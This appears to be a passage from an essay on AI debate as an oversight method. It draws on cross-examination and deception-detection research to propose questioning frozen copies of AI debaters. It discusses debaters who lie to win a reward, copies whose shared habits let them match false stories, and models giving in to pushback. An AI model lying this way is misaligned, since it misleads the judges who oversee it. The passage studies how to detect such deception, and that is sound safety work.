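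### What cross-examination does to accurate testimony

In court, a cross-examiner works for the opposing side, may ask leading questions and wants particular answers. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and tested what they remembered. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister (a courtroom lawyer) cross-examined each student. Valentine and Maras had told the barrister that the client would benefit if the witness changed four particular points. Of the witnesses, 73% changed their answers on at least one of these points, 14% changed three, and none changed all four.

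Cross-examination can lower accuracy even if it changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. In one experiment, 9- and 10-year-olds changed more than 40% of their correct answers about an event they had witnessed. They changed an even larger share of their wrong answers, but their overall accuracy fell. Suppose a child gets 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions right. If the child then changes 6 of the 15 right answers and 4 of the 5 wrong ones, 13 are right. Accuracy also fell among 5- and 6-year-olds, whether the cross-examination came a few days after the first interview or eight months later.

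*The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* tests the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore's 1904 claim that cross-examination is an excellent way to discover the truth. Adults coached some children to report a misdeed they hadn't seen and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and was not coached. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. Cross-examination was better than a second ordinary interview at getting them to tell the truth, but it also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations.

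Someone watching a child change an answer can't easily tell which of these has happened. In another study, adults judging whether children were telling the truth were right 49.4% of the time after ordinary questioning and 52.3% after cross-examination. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, in *Disorder in the Courtroom* (2012), point out that courts have made testifying easier for children in many ways, such as letting them speak by video link, but have not changed cross-examination.

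### What legal cross-examination establishes

De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination* that the main aim of cross-examination is to provide higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is. Lawyers often don't try to show that the witness's claim is false. Suppose a witness says they saw the defendant in the street, and the lawyer shows that the street was dark. The defendant may still have been there, but the testimony is less reliable. The darkness would weaken testimony for the defence just as much.

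De Benedetto and Peruzzi match real cases to four ways in which philosophers think such evidence can work:

- It can lead a court to set testimony aside. Their example is the English case *R v Turnbull*, which led to rules requiring judges to direct juries carefully when a case relies on eyewitness identification.
- It can cut the link between testimony and what it was meant to show. In a Colombian case about a student's death in 2010, a security guard said that he had seen an attack, but records showed that he was on duty far away that night.
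- It can outweigh the original evidence. At O. J. Simpson's trial in 1995, the detective who found a bloody glove denied under oath that he had used racist language, and the defence had recordings of him using it. On their account, the jury's reasons to distrust the detective outweighed what the glove seemed to show.
- It can show that the witness wasn't able to judge what they saw or heard. After a shooting in an Ontario bar in 1978, a witness reported a remark suggesting that the killing was planned, but admitted under questioning that he had been very drunk.

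They accept that the four may be versions of one mechanism that nobody has described properly yet. They also accept that cross-examination sometimes produces direct evidence against a claim, but they regard this as secondary.

Together, the cases and the psychology suggest that some kinds of inconsistency deserve more weight than others. The security guard's story conflicted with records from outside his testimony, the kind of inconsistency that best separates liars from truth tellers. The Ontario witness didn't mention the remark in his first police statement and added it months later. In Gilbert and Fisher's data, details that people added later were usually accurate, so his drunkenness was probably the better reason for doubt.

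### How a frozen copy differs from a human witness

A frozen copy lacks some of the abilities that help human liars stay consistent, but not all of them:

| | Human interviewee | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing before the first statement | Liars do this more than truth tellers | Possible in training and private reasoning |
| Rehearsing between interviews | Possible | Impossible |
| Remembering an earlier interview | Yes | Only if it took place before the freeze |
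| Remembering the subject | Memory fades and changes | The saved text stays the same |
| Answering the same question again | The earlier answer affects the next | Each copy answers independently |
| Pressure from the questioner | Can build up during an interview | Starts again with each copy |

Liars and truth tellers differ very little in consistency across repeated interviews, but this human finding matters least for frozen copies. Liars can match their earlier answers because they remember them, whereas a frozen copy has no record of what the live debater said later. Interviewers have to work hard to create a similar situation with people. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) interviewed people again a week later without warning and made them answer quickly, so that they couldn't rely on repeating themselves. Even when dishonest debaters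 can't repeat earlier answers, they might not contradict themselves more than honest ones, and nobody seems to have measured this.

Honest copies of a model give inconsistent answers because of sampling noise and vague claims, though not because of fading memory. A copy without its private reasoning may also have to reconstruct what it meant, as a truthful witness does.

A program can also measure how much a particular debater's answers vary by putting the same question to fresh copies of it. An interviewer can't easily do this with a person. If one student places the nearest diners by the window and their partner places them by the door, the interviewer doesn't know how often either would give that answer, and asking again doesn't help because they remember what they said. Measuring the variation should help a judge avoid false accusations like those against the 40% of truthful students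 flagged by the questions about position.

Liars can still prepare before their first statement, and copies of a debater may match each other better than people do, even on questions they didn't prepare for. Suppose two lying students forgot to agree who finished eating first. If each picks a name at random, they match half the time. If two copies of a debater each have a 90% chance of picking one particular name, they match 82% of the time without planning, because they share habits. Unexpected questions may therefore expose lies by copies less often than lies by pairs of people.

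This matters less in a debate than in a police interview. If two suspects keep giving the same false account, the police need outside evidence to disprove it. The tenant can dispute the letting agent's argument whichever meaning of "close" the copies settle on. Similarly, the thesis *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* finds that liars' attempts to counter an interviewer's techniques may fail, or may succeed only by weakening another kind of consistency. A debater facing an obfuscated argument, however, is in a position closer to that of the police.

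Late disclosure of evidence is probably the closest human equivalent of questioning a frozen copy of a model. In both cases, the person or model answers before knowing what the questioner will use against them. A police officer who reveals the fingerprints too early can't undo it, but a developer can question a copy from before the disclosure. However, the large effect in the human studies depends on facts that an independent person accepts. In a debate, the honest debater may know where the station is while the judge doesn't. We should expect a comparable effect only when the judge can check the fact, for example by testing whether 7 is prime or reading a verified quotation.

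Leading questions are still a danger, since models also give in to pushback. Using a fresh copy each time stops pressure from carrying over from one question to the next, but a questioner can ask every copy the same leading question. The children who withdrew true accusations are a reason to test how often honest copies change their answers when asked the questions debaters use.

A contradiction also counts for more in debate than in court. When a lawyer discredits a witness, the jury may still not know what happened. Under the 2020 rules, a single lie can decide the debate because the judge assumes that at least one debater is honest, which courts don't assume about witnesses. If the judge applies the rule to a lie about a side issue, a debater with the correct answer could lose, just as a jury might discount real evidence because of who found it. This risk doesn't arise when the tenant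 uses a copy's answer only to learn what "close" means, because the tenant is then disputing the claim, not the agent's honesty.

Two weaknesses of the human research matter less for debate. First, when few people lie, most accusations are wrong. But if each debate assigns one side the worse answer, half the debaters are defending a worse answer, and accusations based on the questions about position would be right 67% of the time, compared with 18% when one suspect in ten lies. Second, most of the experiments involve students who lie because a researcher asked them to, with little at stake beyond a small prize, so critics reasonably doubt that they behave like criminal suspects. But a debater who defends an assigned answer to win a reward is in much the same position as those students.
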